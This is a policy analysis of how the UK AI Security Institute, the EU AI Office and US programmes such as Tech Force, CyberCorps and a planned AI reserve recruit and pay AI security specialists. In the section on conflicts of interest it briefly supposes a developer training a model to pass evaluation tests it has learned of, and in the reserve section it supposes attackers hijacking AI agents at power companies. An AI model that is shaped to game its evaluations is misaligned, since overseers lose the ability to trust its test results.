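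Insiders also tend to do well in these competitions. *Civil service appointments down by 38%* (Markson, 2025) reported that 74 per cent of winners of externally advertised competitions for the most senior British posts in 2024–25 were already civil servants. That may be fine for running a department, but AISI was looking for skills that the civil service did not have.

Nationality rules reduce the number of candidates further, though the AI Security Institute (AISI) has unusual freedom. According to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Applicants for its other jobs must meet the normal civil service rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain or EU settled status.

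Security vetting can exclude people whom the nationality rules let in. The careers page gives two years of recent UK residence as the usual minimum for the two lower levels of national security clearance, and ten years for Developed Vetting, the highest. In July 2026, however, the AI Security Institute (AISI) told applicants for its *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* job that they should normally have lived in the UK for five years. A researcher who moved from San Francisco last month could get a visa for that job but would not normally qualify for the clearance. There is a sensible reason for the rule, since officials cannot easily check the background of someone who has lived abroad. Not every AISI job needs clearance, and the head of one of its red teams, Xander Davies, is a 25-year-old American.

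### What AISI asked for in 2024

British law normally requires the civil service to appoint people on merit, after a fair and open competition. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Civil Service Commission make exceptions when the needs of the service justify or a government employment scheme requires them. The Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten categories, including temporary appointments, secondments from other employers and highly specialist skills.

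The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the business case that AISI brought to the Commission in 2024. AISI argued that its team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that the jobs needed AI skills unavailable elsewhere in government.

Departments could already legally make temporary appointments without open competition, and many of these don't need the Commission's approval. But the Commission has to approve each one in advance if the job is at Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service (roughly, a director) or if the salary reaches that band's minimum. AISI wanted to hire many research engineers, and its better-paid specialists reached the threshold through their salaries. A research engineer with no staff therefore needed the same individual approval as the director of a large government programme.

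The Commission's solution was a "class approval". Instead of examining each candidate, it approves a type of appointment once, before anyone knows who will get the job. The pilot ran as follows:

1. AISI and the Commission agreed on the kinds of job that the approval would cover and how AISI would assess candidates. This had to include several technical and behavioural interviews.
2. AISI hired a small number of people within these limits, without a separate request for each.
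3. It reported the appointments to the Commission, which checked that AISI had kept to the conditions.
4. As AISI's processes and reporting improved, the Commission raised the number of exceptions that its parent department, DSIT, could use.

The Civil Service Commission also publishes senior-paid appointments by name. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people at AISI for April to September 2025, including research engineers, the head of alignment and the chief information security officer. All 15 had temporary appointments of 24 months.

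### Did the pilot work?

The Commission calls the pilot successful. Jade Leung, then AISI's technology chief and now its vice-chair, says it enabled the institute "to compete successfully" for people in demand worldwide. Both organisations designed the pilot, so they are not neutral judges of it. The Commission's account also contains no figures on how long hiring took before and after, how many candidates accepted an offer, or how many stayed.

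The 15 names are better evidence because they prove that AISI used the route for technical jobs at senior pay, though not that it hired anybody in a week. Candidates for the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* job in August 2026 had to apply, go through a screening interview, complete a test at home, and then pass technical, behavioural and leadership interviews, all before security clearance. The class approval saves the time that a formal competition or a separate request to the Commission would take, but candidates still go through a long selection. AISI also continues to advertise jobs publicly, so the exception is only one of its hiring routes.

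The Commission reports that it has since used the approach with other organisations, but does not name them. Its published list includes a school improvement adviser at the Department for Education, four academics at the Foreign Office, a digital specialist at DSIT and 12 lawyers on loan to the competition regulator. Some of these may have had "bulk" approvals, which cover a group of people the department has already chosen, so they did not necessarily follow AISI's model. All were secondments, in which another employer lends someone to the government temporarily. AISI was the only body on the list that used the approvals to hire its own temporary staff.

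A serious argument against making this easier is that open competition protects the public from patronage, and a department in a hurry can easily find a reason to skip it. After several appointments attracted attention in 2024, the Commission reviewed the exceptions that departments had made on their own authority that July and August. It was largely satisfied but made six recommendations, including clearer justifications and better tracking. By the follow-up that began in December 2025, only about half of the organisations had fully implemented them.

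AISI's exception carries less risk of patronage than most, because an unqualified friend of a minister would struggle to pass a technical interview about language models. The number of cases is also still manageable. *Reflections on our work as 2025 ends* (Owen, 2025) reports that the Commission considered 442 exceptions between January and November, 176 of them at Pay Band 2 or above. But if many departments had class approvals, the Commission would have to rely much more on the departments' own reports.

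Because of the 24-month limit, the first people on the list will reach the end of their terms in about spring 2027. To keep them, AISI will then need either the Commission's approval to extend their contracts at that level of pay or another legal route.

### The technical talent allowance

The exception lets AISI choose people quickly but does not raise their pay. AISI therefore divides the salary into two parts, an ordinary civil service base salary for the grade and a "technical talent allowance" that brings the total closer to the market rate. Staff receive both in their monthly pay and can spend the allowance as they like.

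*Research Scientist*, a 2025 advertisement from the AI Security Institute, offered a junior specialist at Level 3 a total of £65,000 to £75,000. The base salary was £35,720, and the rest was an allowance of £29,280 to £39,280, paid as an exception to the normal pay scale. At the top of the range, the allowance made up 52 per cent of total pay.

By July 2026 the base salary for Level 3 had risen by nearly 12 per cent to £39,850. The total was still £65,000 to £75,000, because AISI had reduced the allowance by the same £4,130. The same happened at the other levels.

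| Level | Total pay | Base in 2025 | Base in 2026 | Employer's pension contribution in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £21,613 |

The last column is calculated from AISI's pension terms. The institute contributes a generous 28.97 per cent of base salary, but nothing on the rest of a person's pay. Somebody at Level 3 on £75,000 gets a contribution of about £11,545 a year, or 15 per cent of total salary. If the whole salary counted, the contribution would be about £21,728, roughly £10,200 more. Moving from Level 6 to Level 7 raises salary by at least £10,000 but doesn't increase the pension contribution.

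For the same reason, the higher base salary in 2026 benefited staff even though total pay did not change. At the same contribution rate, the extra £4,130 adds about £1,200 a year to a Level 3 employee's pension.

The split lets the government pay a specialist £75,000 without promoting her to a grade meant for managers or giving everyone else on her grade a claim to the same money. It also saves on pensions. AISI's technical jobs are outside the pay framework for the government's other digital and data specialists, on the grounds that the jobs require deep expertise in frontier AI. A department would find it harder to make that argument for giving an ordinary software developer a similar allowance.

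The main weakness is that AISI's total advertised pay was the same in 2025 and 2026, while prices rose and companies competed harder for the same people. AISI could respond by raising the allowance, but only if somebody agrees to the increase.

### Stricter vetting for less pay at the Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute's Offensive Security Unit, which develops AI-based attacks so that defenders can prepare for them, is trying to hire people similar to AISI's on worse terms. In June 2026 the institute offered its security researchers £45,505 to £51,465 on two-year contracts. AISI's technical scale starts £13,535 above the top of that range.

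The vetting is also stricter. Applicants must be eligible for Developed Vetting, and their covering letter must give their current nationality, nationality at birth, town of birth, and where they have lived for the past ten years. The institute warns that previous nationalities and foreign connections can also rule somebody out.

This leaves people who have lived in Britain for a long time, know how to break into computer systems and will work for about £50,000. Some certainly exist, and the institute helps by accepting practical experience in place of a degree. But many of them could apply to AISI instead. A few weeks later, AISI advertised a security engineering job in the same city that paid at least £65,000, required a lower clearance and was open to people who had never specialised in security. The two bodies compete for staff even though they are partners in LASR, the government's AI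 security research programme, and only AISI has a talent allowance.

### The European Union's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has greater legal powers than AISI but more trouble hiring staff to use them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the developers of the most advanced models, request access to the models and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when these powers took effect.

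According to Transformer, the office advertised salaries in 2025 of $55,000 to $120,000. AISI pays technical staff about $87,000 to $195,000, at the exchange rate the New York Times used. The difference in take-home pay is smaller because, as the European Commission tells applicants, EU staff pay a low EU tax instead of national income tax, and some get an allowance for living abroad. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, thought the office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector.

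The European Commission's AI Office offers less attractive terms. *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 contract jobs during 2027, if the budget allows. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six years. Applicants must be EU citizens and know a second EU language. They register in a central database and fill in a separate form. When a job comes up, officials search the forms for the best matches, who may then have to sit a multiple-choice test and attend an interview. Passing the test does not guarantee an offer. The deadline was 8 September 2026, so somebody who applied on time could still be waiting in late 2027.

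The office wants people who can protect model weights, attack AI systems and assess how much a model could help a hacker. AISI, the AI companies and every large security firm want them too. Most of these specialists would probably have started work elsewhere before the Commission had searched its database.

Senior jobs have taken the longest to fill. The EU's AI Office had no head of AI safety from its creation in June 2024 until December 2025, when Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported that an official with two decades in digital policy had got the job. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. Euronews (2025) found in May 2025 that the Commission still had nobody in the post, despite dozens of applications. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*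 reports that an Oxford professor got the job around the time enforcement began, well over a year and a half after applications closed.

The office has had more success with junior staff. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. By autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to at least 160. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the Commission, in a parliamentary reply in 2026, gave a total of just over 140, with more than 40 in the safety unit. Either the office recruited fewer people than planned or people left almost as fast as others arrived.

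The EU's AI Office has kept planning to add staff. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan for another 53 people in November 2025. At the end of July 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the office was expanding by 38. Yet *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relayed a New York Times finding in October that the safety unit had only about 40 people and that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement. The new staff may have joined other units or may not have arrived.

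By August 2025 AISI employed about 250 people, about 90 of them in technical roles. At least two of the AI Office's staff moved there that year. AISI had several advantages over the AI Office, so pay alone does not explain the difference in hiring. It began with more than twice the AI Office's budget, it could hire almost any nationality for technical jobs, and it is in London, where many AI researchers already live. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of AI experts with European nationality is very small and that few of them choose to live in Brussels. If she is right, a talent allowance alone would not solve the problem, because the citizenship rule would still exclude most of the world's specialists.

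### Why people accept less money

Geoffrey Irving led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he became one of AISI's research directors and then its chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that he joined partly because coordination between AI developers and the rest of society was important and too few people were working on it. Two years later, in *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he called working there his favourite job so far.

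His later essay describes how the job let him inform government decisions, which a researcher at a large company may go years without doing. In his first few days, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. Afterwards he often met ministers' advisers and senior officials who wanted to understand AI and could act on what they learned.

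When Irving left DeepMind, he assumed that most useful technical work on safety had to happen inside an AI company, where researchers have full access to the models. He later came to think that company teams choose from a fairly narrow set of approaches, partly because of groupthink, and that independent researchers can try others. In its job advertisements, AISI offers researchers early access to several frontier models, plenty of computing power and freedom from "product pressure".

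These attractions depend partly on the companies. AISI's researchers do not learn how developers train their top models, and Irving accepts that work requiring full access to a model's internals is easier at a company. Early access is one of AISI's best arguments to applicants, but it is less secure than a job advertisement may suggest, and AISI lost it for a few weeks in September 2026.

Accounts such as Irving's come from people who took the job, and those who turned AISI down rarely publish theirs. Irving also wrote his second account partly to find his successor. Still, AISI has hired more than 100 technical staff at a fraction of what the top companies pay, which would be hard to explain if candidates cared only about money. Some of these staff describe the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they can afford a large pay cut more easily for two years than for a whole career.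 The American Tech Force also hires for limited terms.

### Unequal pay

The allowance creates a pay gap between technical specialists and the people who work beside them. The AI Security Institute's *Grants Manager* lists a salary of £54,415 to £64,995, the top of which is £5 below the lowest total pay for a technical specialist. A Level 5 specialist's base salary of £61,620 falls in the same range, but the allowance raises the total to at least £105,000. Total pay can therefore differ by more than £40,000 between two colleagues with similar base salaries.

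Paying an allowance only to people who test AI models could easily cause resentment, particularly among the colleagues who write the contracts, run the grants and brief ministers, without whom the research would have no effect. Nobody seems to have published evidence that it has. The pay gap with other departments may be more awkward. A cyber security specialist at another ministry who fixes the flaws that AI finds might well ask why they don't get the allowance.

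### Shares and future employers

Specialists who come from AI companies often own shares in them. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026. An investor who sold £10,000 of stock at the earlier price would have given up about £2.2 million, ignoring the effect of new shares. Hogarth called his decision "expensive" but right.

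Testers who own shares in the company they are testing have a conflict of interest. A bad test result from AISI can delay a product or damage the company's reputation, so they would lose money by reporting it. Testers with shares in a competitor would have the opposite incentive. Selling the shares removes both problems, but it can cost a former employee far more than the pay cut from joining the government. A government will lose some candidates if it requires them to sell, but will have trouble defending its test results if it doesn't.

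The prospect of a future job at an AI company is a harder conflict of interest to deal with than shares, which staff can sell. A tester who expects to apply to OpenAI next year may be reluctant to embarrass the company, although it might equally want to hire whoever found its worst flaw. British officials who leave for outside work are subject to the business appointment rules, which can impose a waiting period or other conditions. Since October 2025, the Civil Service Commission, which approves AISI's exceptions, has also advised on these rules and scrutinised how departments apply them, according to its *New Recruitment Principles Training Workshops*.

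DSIT publishes its decisions on senior officials who leave for other work. When David Knott, the government's chief technology officer, left at the end of 2025 to become a self-employed consultant, the department set conditions that began while he was still in his job. This is sensible because a conflict can start as soon as someone begins looking for other work. The European Commission also applies conflict-of-interest rules to the AI Office's contract staff.

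A former tester brings a new employer knowledge as well as loyalty. Someone who has spent two years writing AISI's attacks knows roughly what the next test will contain, and could help a developer train a model to pass it. They could also help the developer fix the underlying weakness, which is what the government wants. A long ban on working for AI companies would reduce the risk, but it would put off specialists who can return to a seven-figure salary whenever they like. Changing the tests after a tester leaves does less harm to recruitment, and AISI has to replace its tests every few months anyway.

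## Can recruitment programmes supply a larger workforce?

AISI has hired its technical specialists more or less one at a time, with a pay allowance and an exception to the usual civil service rules. Hiring this way can staff an institute, but every department runs software that an AI model can attack, and most have nobody like AISI's researchers. The American government has therefore tried programmes that recruit people by the hundred and spread them across many agencies. These programmes follow four designs.

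| Design | How it works | Who pays | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited-term tour | A technologist joins an agency for a year or two | The agency, as salary | Mostly people early in their careers |
| Scholarship repaid by service | The government pays for a degree, and the graduate then works in a public cyber security job | The government, years before the work starts | Students |
| Reserve of outside experts | Specialists keep their jobs and help the government when it calls them | The government, for clearances and any paid days | Senior people who would not leave a company |
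| Privately funded fellowship | A non-profit organisation selects specialists and places them in public offices | Mainly donors | People who want to try policy work |

A recruitment programme may report how many people showed interest, were hired, started work or stayed. These numbers can differ widely.

### Tech Force

The US Tech Force, the largest current programme, places technologists in federal agencies for limited terms. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched it in December 2025 with the budget office, the General Services Administration and the White House science office, according to OPM's announcement. About 25 technology companies signed up as partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir.

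The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* describes the plan as cohorts of 1,000 fellows who serve for one to two years, in teams of 30 to 40 in most large agencies. Their managers come from the private sector. The institute is close to the Trump administration and supports the programme, so its account is more reliable on what OPM intended than on how well the programme has worked.

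Most of the engineers come from outside the partner companies. According to *Trump Administration Launches Tech Force to Recruit AI Talent for Government Modernization*, the companies' executives give talks to the fellows, and the programme ends with a job fair for public and private employers. OPM also encourages companies to nominate early-career managers, who take a leave of absence to join. The companies benefit because they can hire people who have spent two years, at the government's expense, learning how federal agencies work. A manager on leave from a company that sells software to the agency where they are placed has an obvious conflict of interest.

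OPM recruits the fellows, but agencies have to hire them, onboard them and pay them from their own budgets. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* predicted that this division would cause friction. Tech Force can use a special authority to hire quickly, but this doesn't speed up fellows' security clearances. The America First Policy Institute proposed that Congress give OPM $50 million to cover a third of each fellow's salary. For 1,000 fellows, this implies an average salary of about $150,000 and a total of $150 million a year.

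The administration has since added several branches. NASA Force began in March 2026, and the Pentagon launched a recruitment effort called War Force at the end of June (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). President Trump's executive order of 2 June gave OPM 60 days to expand the ways Tech Force hires and places cyber security specialists. In August OPM told agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans and set a government-wide goal that at least 33 per cent of external hires be early-career workers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

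### How many Tech Force recruits have started work?

The programme's published figures count different things:

| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| First month | More than 35,000 | Expressions of interest |
| May 2026 | About 200 | People hired |
| May 2026 | 10 | People who had started work |
| June 2026 | About 60 | People who had started work |
| 17 November 2026 | About 500 | People at work in agencies |
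| End of 2026 | 1,000 | Goal |

The figures from May onwards come from FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor, OPM's director, said the programme was "going really well", and an OPM spokesperson promised it would reach its goal. Between June and mid-November the number of recruits at work grew by roughly 90 a month. OPM would need to place people about four times as fast to get from 500 to 1,000 in the last six weeks of the year, which include the Christmas holidays. It could still announce 1,000 recruits if it counted everyone who had accepted a job. In May, only one in 20 of the people it had hired had started work.

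Finding interested people was clearly not the main obstacle. Even if nine out of ten of the 35,000 people who expressed interest were unsuitable or not serious, OPM would have had 3,500 candidates for 1,000 jobs. The delays came after candidates had been found. Dawn Zimmer, chief information officer at the Energy Department, said in June that it takes a long time to get new staff started even after Tech Force has found them. Pete Waterman, who runs the federal programme for approving cloud services, wrote in August that the legal preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult. The government temporarily put Waterman on leave after that post, which may have discouraged other officials from describing such problems in public.

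On 9 December, *The Trump administration is recruiting AI engineers to defend federal systems* (Curi, 2026) reported a new call for cyber security engineers to look for vulnerabilities across government systems and develop defences that use AI. This work is much closer to AI security than Tech Force's original purpose, which was to modernise government technology in general, with early plans that included a platform for the tax authority. OPM has not said how many of the 500 engineers work on security, so they cannot all be counted as AI security specialists.

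In the December call, OPM also asks for candidates who have already assessed an organisation's defences and then designed and built new ones. A programme for beginners may struggle to supply them, because somebody two years out of university has rarely done both. Congress has not yet given the programme its own budget. The first fellows started only in spring 2026, so nobody knows how many will stay to the end of their terms or move into permanent jobs.

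### Earlier hiring drives

Tech Force has several predecessors. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered a government-wide drive to hire AI specialists. The White House counted more than 150 hires by April 2024, more than 200 by July and more than 250 by October. The Department of Homeland Security started its own "AI Corps", with a target of 50 people, and announced the first ten in June 2024.

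These are counts of hires, and they include people in what the Biden White House called "AI-enabling" jobs, such as managing data or technology projects. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in September 2024 that agencies had carried out all 13 of the order's management and staffing requirements it examined, such as setting up a task force on recruitment and reviewing hiring rules. The audit did not measure whether agencies gained the expertise they needed. President Trump cancelled Biden's order and froze federal hiring on his first day back in office, in January 2025. There seems to be no public count of how many of the 250 remained a year later.

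The two administrations have recruited in similar ways. *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* (Newhouse, 2026) found that Kupor was promoting websites for student jobs, shared postings that several agencies can hire from, and technology recruiting programmes, all of which the Biden administration had also used. The US Digital Corps, a two-year fellowship for early-career technologists, began under Biden and has survived the change of president. *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (Robles, 2026) reported in July that its latest class was its biggest.

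The Department of Homeland Security tried a more ambitious reform, the Cybersecurity Talent Management System. In 2014, Congress allowed the department to set its own hiring rules and salaries for cyber security staff. Under the system, the department tests what applicants can do instead of relying on degrees and years of service, and it can pay them market rates. Salaries were normally capped at the vice-president's, which was then $255,800.

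The system took seven years to build and opened in November 2021. The department aimed to fill 150 priority jobs in the first year, although it had reported more than 2,000 cyber security vacancies that summer. A few months before the launch, its 60-day recruitment sprint under the old rules had brought in nearly 300 people and led to another 500 provisional job offers. The comparison is imperfect because the new system was meant for specialists whom the old rules could not attract, but it suggests that sustained attention from senior officials can fill ordinary cyber security jobs faster than a new personnel system. Better pay and better tests of candidates are more valuable for the few posts, such as those testing AI models, where ordinary salaries are far too low to attract specialists.

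Federal pay limits remain a problem for those posts. According to the America First Policy Institute, the main federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, almost exactly what Britain's AISI pays its best-paid technical staff below senior leadership. Bonuses could raise the total to $250,600, and OPM can approve more for positions it considers critical. The institute puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000. It wants Congress to let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal rules on selection and pay, as the Pentagon already can. This would be a small programme, but it would probably do more for model testing than hiring several hundred more beginners.

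### CyberCorps

Scholarships are meant to avoid the pay problem by recruiting people before companies do. Since the early 2000s, the US National Science Foundation has run CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service, which pays students to study cyber security if they agree to work for the government afterwards. The full scholarship and stipend last up to three years, according to MeriTalk's *OPM, NSF Defer Job Obligations for CyberCorps Graduates Amid Shutdown*.

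Terms vary by university. Georgetown University offers up to two years of tuition, with a stipend and money for books, travel, health insurance and professional development. Graduates owe service for as long as their scholarship lasted, with a minimum of one year. Students with more than a year of funding must also complete a summer internship in government. According to a CISA posting on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site, graduates who complete their service can move into a permanent post without competing for it again.

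The grants often reach six figures. If a two-year scholarship costs $120,000, the government spends $60,000 for each year of service the graduate owes, plus a salary. That $60,000 is more than AISI's allowance for a junior specialist, which was worth roughly $40,000 to $50,000 a year, and the graduate is a beginner. But many graduates stay longer than required, which lowers the cost per year. The programme also adds to the supply of specialists instead of moving them from one employer to another.

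CyberCorps graduates must find a qualifying job within 18 months, or their grant becomes a loan. This protects taxpayers from students who take the money and then work in the private sector, but it also holds students responsible for whether the government is hiring, which they cannot control. In 2022, a GAO audit found that the agencies in charge fully met only 13 of the 19 legal requirements selected for review, and that the programme lacked a proper strategy for managing its risks.

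In 2025 the government stopped hiring, and from February graduates received notices cancelling their jobs at NASA, the health department and the Pentagon's contract management agency, according to nearly a dozen emails described by Defense One (2025). CyberScoop spoke to many participants who regretted joining. They had trained for public service at the government's request and now faced large debts because it had withdrawn the jobs.

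In November 2025, during a long government shutdown, OPM responded by promising a "mass deferment" that would give graduates more time to find work, though they would still need a job to clear the debt. The next month CISA offered 100 internships to CyberCorps students, according to Route Fifty's *CISA opens 100 applications for CyberCorps students* (2025). But CISA then cancelled its summer 2026 internships because of funding problems at its parent department. CyberMaterial's *CISA Cancels CyberCorps Summer Internships* notes that for some applicants this was the second disrupted year in a row.

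CyberCorps trained people at government expense but did not provide jobs for all of them. Some 2025 graduates were looking for posts while OPM was advertising a shortage of technologists. They were still looking in December 2025, when OPM launched Tech Force with a publicity campaign. Some of them may have joined Tech Force, but OPM has published no figure.

The damage could last, because a scholarship depends on students' trust, and students deciding whether to accept $120,000 will ask recent graduates what happened to them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* nonetheless proposes a similar scholarship for graduate study in AI, on the sensible grounds that government pay is most competitive with private pay at the start of a career. Such a scheme would be safer if the government cancelled the debt of any graduate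 it failed to offer a suitable job.

### The AI National Security Strategic Reserve

Most senior researchers at AI companies will not join a two-year programme for beginners or go back to university. A reserve is meant to recruit them by asking for much less of their time. In June 2026 the White House, in its memorandum NSPM-11, gave OPM 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, in coordination with the Department of Homeland Security. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* promises "top non-governmental experts". The memorandum does not set the reserve's size, its budget or a date by which it must be ready, so OPM could comply just by starting work.

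The deadline passed in early October. On 1 December OPM briefly published a draft recruitment website at scout.gov. According to a Washington Sun report summarised in *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026), volunteers would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies, for instance on where advanced models are reliable and where they fail. Applicants would need US citizenship and a security clearance. An OPM spokesperson confirmed that staff had published the draft in error. So OPM was preparing to recruit, but there is no public sign yet that anyone has joined the reserve.

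Security clearance is the hardest practical problem. The background check for access to secrets can take many months, so members of a reserve have to complete it before an emergency. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues that "days matter" in a crisis, while federal hiring usually takes months. It recommends faster vetting, a pool of experts who already hold clearances, and "zero-hour" contracts, which companies sign in advance so that their staff can start as soon as the government needs them.

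OPM could set up the reserve quickly by accepting only people who already have a security clearance, but it would mostly get former officials and employees of defence contractors. Many researchers at AI companies have never held a clearance, and a large share are not American citizens. Sponsoring new clearances would let OPM reach more of the people it wants, but the first of them may not be available for a year.

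Pay matters less in a reserve, because members keep their private salaries. According to the draft website, they would probably become special government employees, a temporary status that allows up to 130 days of work a year. The America First Policy Institute suggested using this status for a "Tech Force Reserve" and a $100 million Pentagon pilot to cover pay and clearances. Few employers would release a leading researcher for half the working year, so reservists would likely serve far fewer than 130 days. A hundred reservists serving ten days a year would supply 1,000 days of work, about as much as four full-time employees. A reserve could be very useful in the week after a major attack, but it cannot replace the staff who test models and fix software every day.

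Conflicts of interest are harder to manage with reservists than with permanent staff, because reservists go back to their companies afterwards. According to the draft website, volunteers would never advise on matters tied to their own employers. Suppose attackers have hijacked agents based on an OpenAI model at several power companies. The rule would exclude the reservists who understand that model best, because they work at OpenAI. A reservist from Anthropic could advise, but would be judging a competitor's product and might learn its secrets. A university researcher would have fewer conflicts but has probably never seen the model's internal workings.

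The government could deal with part of this by having OpenAI's engineers explain how the model behaves, openly as the company's representatives, while reservists without a stake in the outcome advise on what to do. OPM was still working on its conflict-of-interest rules when the draft appeared. Dan Meyer, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, warned that strict rules apply even to unpaid advisers: "It has been tried, and it has been difficult." Small Wars Journal also identifies conflicts over intellectual property, since a reservist might solve a government problem with a technique that belongs to an employer.

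### Earlier reserves that stalled

The reserve is untested, as Small Wars Journal also points out, but the idea is not as "novel" as the journal says. The Washington Examiner's *Will Trump's AI talent reserve succeed where the last one stalled?* recalls that the federal government suddenly had to find and train a new generation of technical specialists when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. The year before, President Dwight Eisenhower had set up the National Defense Executive Reserve, which trained business executives to take over government jobs in a national emergency. Later presidents renewed it on paper, most recently in 2012, but the emergency it was meant for never came and it has had little practical role for decades.

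A more recent plan was closer to what OPM is now attempting. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise it, proposed a digital reserve whose members would work for the government at least 38 days a year. Representatives Tony Gonzales, a Republican, and Robin Kelly, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create a National Digital Reserve Corps that year and again in 2023, but Congress passed neither version.

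The digital corps stalled because its supporters waited for a law. President Trump avoided that delay by using a memorandum for the Strategic Reserve, so OPM could begin at once. But a later president can cancel a memorandum as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's hiring order. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the reserve has no funding from Congress and no basis in statute, and the group wants Congress to create it in the annual defence act. This seems worth doing, because an expert has little reason to spend a year getting a clearance for a body that may not exist after the next election.

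A law would not solve the other problem, which is that reservists who never serve lose touch with the offices they are supposed to help, as the executive reserve of the 1950s illustrates. A member who last visited an agency three years ago does not know its current systems or staff, and AI models change far more in three years than factories did in the 1950s. OPM would have to run regular exercises, which cost money and take up some of the few days members can give.

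### Privately funded fellowships

Private organisations can move faster because they can choose people without following federal hiring rules. In June 2026 Horizon announced an AI Rapid Response Fellowship that would place experienced technical and policy staff in federal offices as soon as possible. TechCongress similarly places technologists in congressional offices.

These offices need the help badly. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* quotes a congressman who thinks Congress must "dramatically increase" its basic knowledge before it can legislate well on AI. The article also describes lobbyists for large AI companies circulating draft bills. A member of Congress without a technologist on the staff would struggle to tell what such a bill would do.

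Donors pay for much of the fellowship, so it costs the public little, but they can also influence which specialists the government gets. Horizon's early money came largely from Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who had also invested in Anthropic. In 2023 Politico reported critics' concern that the fellows directed Congress's attention towards catastrophic risks and away from harms AI was already causing. Horizon replied that its funders do not choose fellows or direct their work. Both points can be true, because a fellowship influences policy through the kind of person it selects, even if nobody directs the fellows' views.

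The Intergovernmental Personnel Act offers an older way of sharing the cost. An agency can temporarily borrow staff from universities, non-profit organisations and publicly funded research centres, and split their salaries with the home institution. The Act does not cover ordinary companies, where most AI specialists now work. The Pentagon has had a separate exchange programme with companies since 2017, and the America First Policy Institute wants to open it to other agencies for AI jobs.

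All these arrangements supply small numbers of people. They suit a minister's office or a congressional committee, where one well-informed person can change a decision, but not a department that needs 50 people to repair its software.

### TechFirst in Britain

Britain starts with younger people. In June 2025 the government announced TechFirst, a £187 million skills programme that builds on CyberFirst, the NCSC's courses, competitions and bursaries for young people. One part, worth £24 million, aims to give a million secondary school pupils some experience of technology and AI over three years. Another offers scholarships to about 1,000 students a year.

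The one million figure counts pupils who take part, so it is not comparable with 500 engineers at work. At £24 per pupil, the money can pay for an online course or a day's activity, which may persuade some pupils to choose computing but cannot teach them to attack a language model. A 14-year-old who took part in 2026 would finish a first degree in about 2033. The scholarships address the problem more directly, but the students, unlike those in CyberCorps, do not owe the government several years of work. That protects them if the government stops hiring, but it also means the NCSC may train people who then join an AI company. The company's British customers would benefit from their skills, though AISI would still have to compete to hire them.

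### Will there be fewer specialists?

The number of computing students in the United States has started to fall. According to the National Student Clearinghouse, undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026. Over two years, undergraduate programmes lost 18 per cent of their students and graduate programmes lost 27 per cent. The loss of graduate students is more serious for AI security, because specialists who test models often have a master's degree or a doctorate.

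Students who did not enrol this autumn would not have graduated until about 2030, so the fall in enrolment does not explain why Tech Force is behind schedule. If students are avoiding the subject because companies now hire fewer beginners, recent graduates have fewer offers and more reason to accept a federal salary. To benefit, the government would have to hire them in the next two or three years, before the smaller classes graduate. In 2025, CyberCorps had such graduates ready to hire, but agencies turned them away.

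### Do AI tools reduce the number of experts a government needs?

If AI tools let each specialist do far more, a smaller workforce might be enough. Governments have some evidence from their own work that these tools help. The British hackathons and AISI's test of its own cloud platform both found serious flaws quickly and at low token cost. RAND found that AI agents make offensive hacking possible for novices, and there is no obvious reason why only attackers should benefit.

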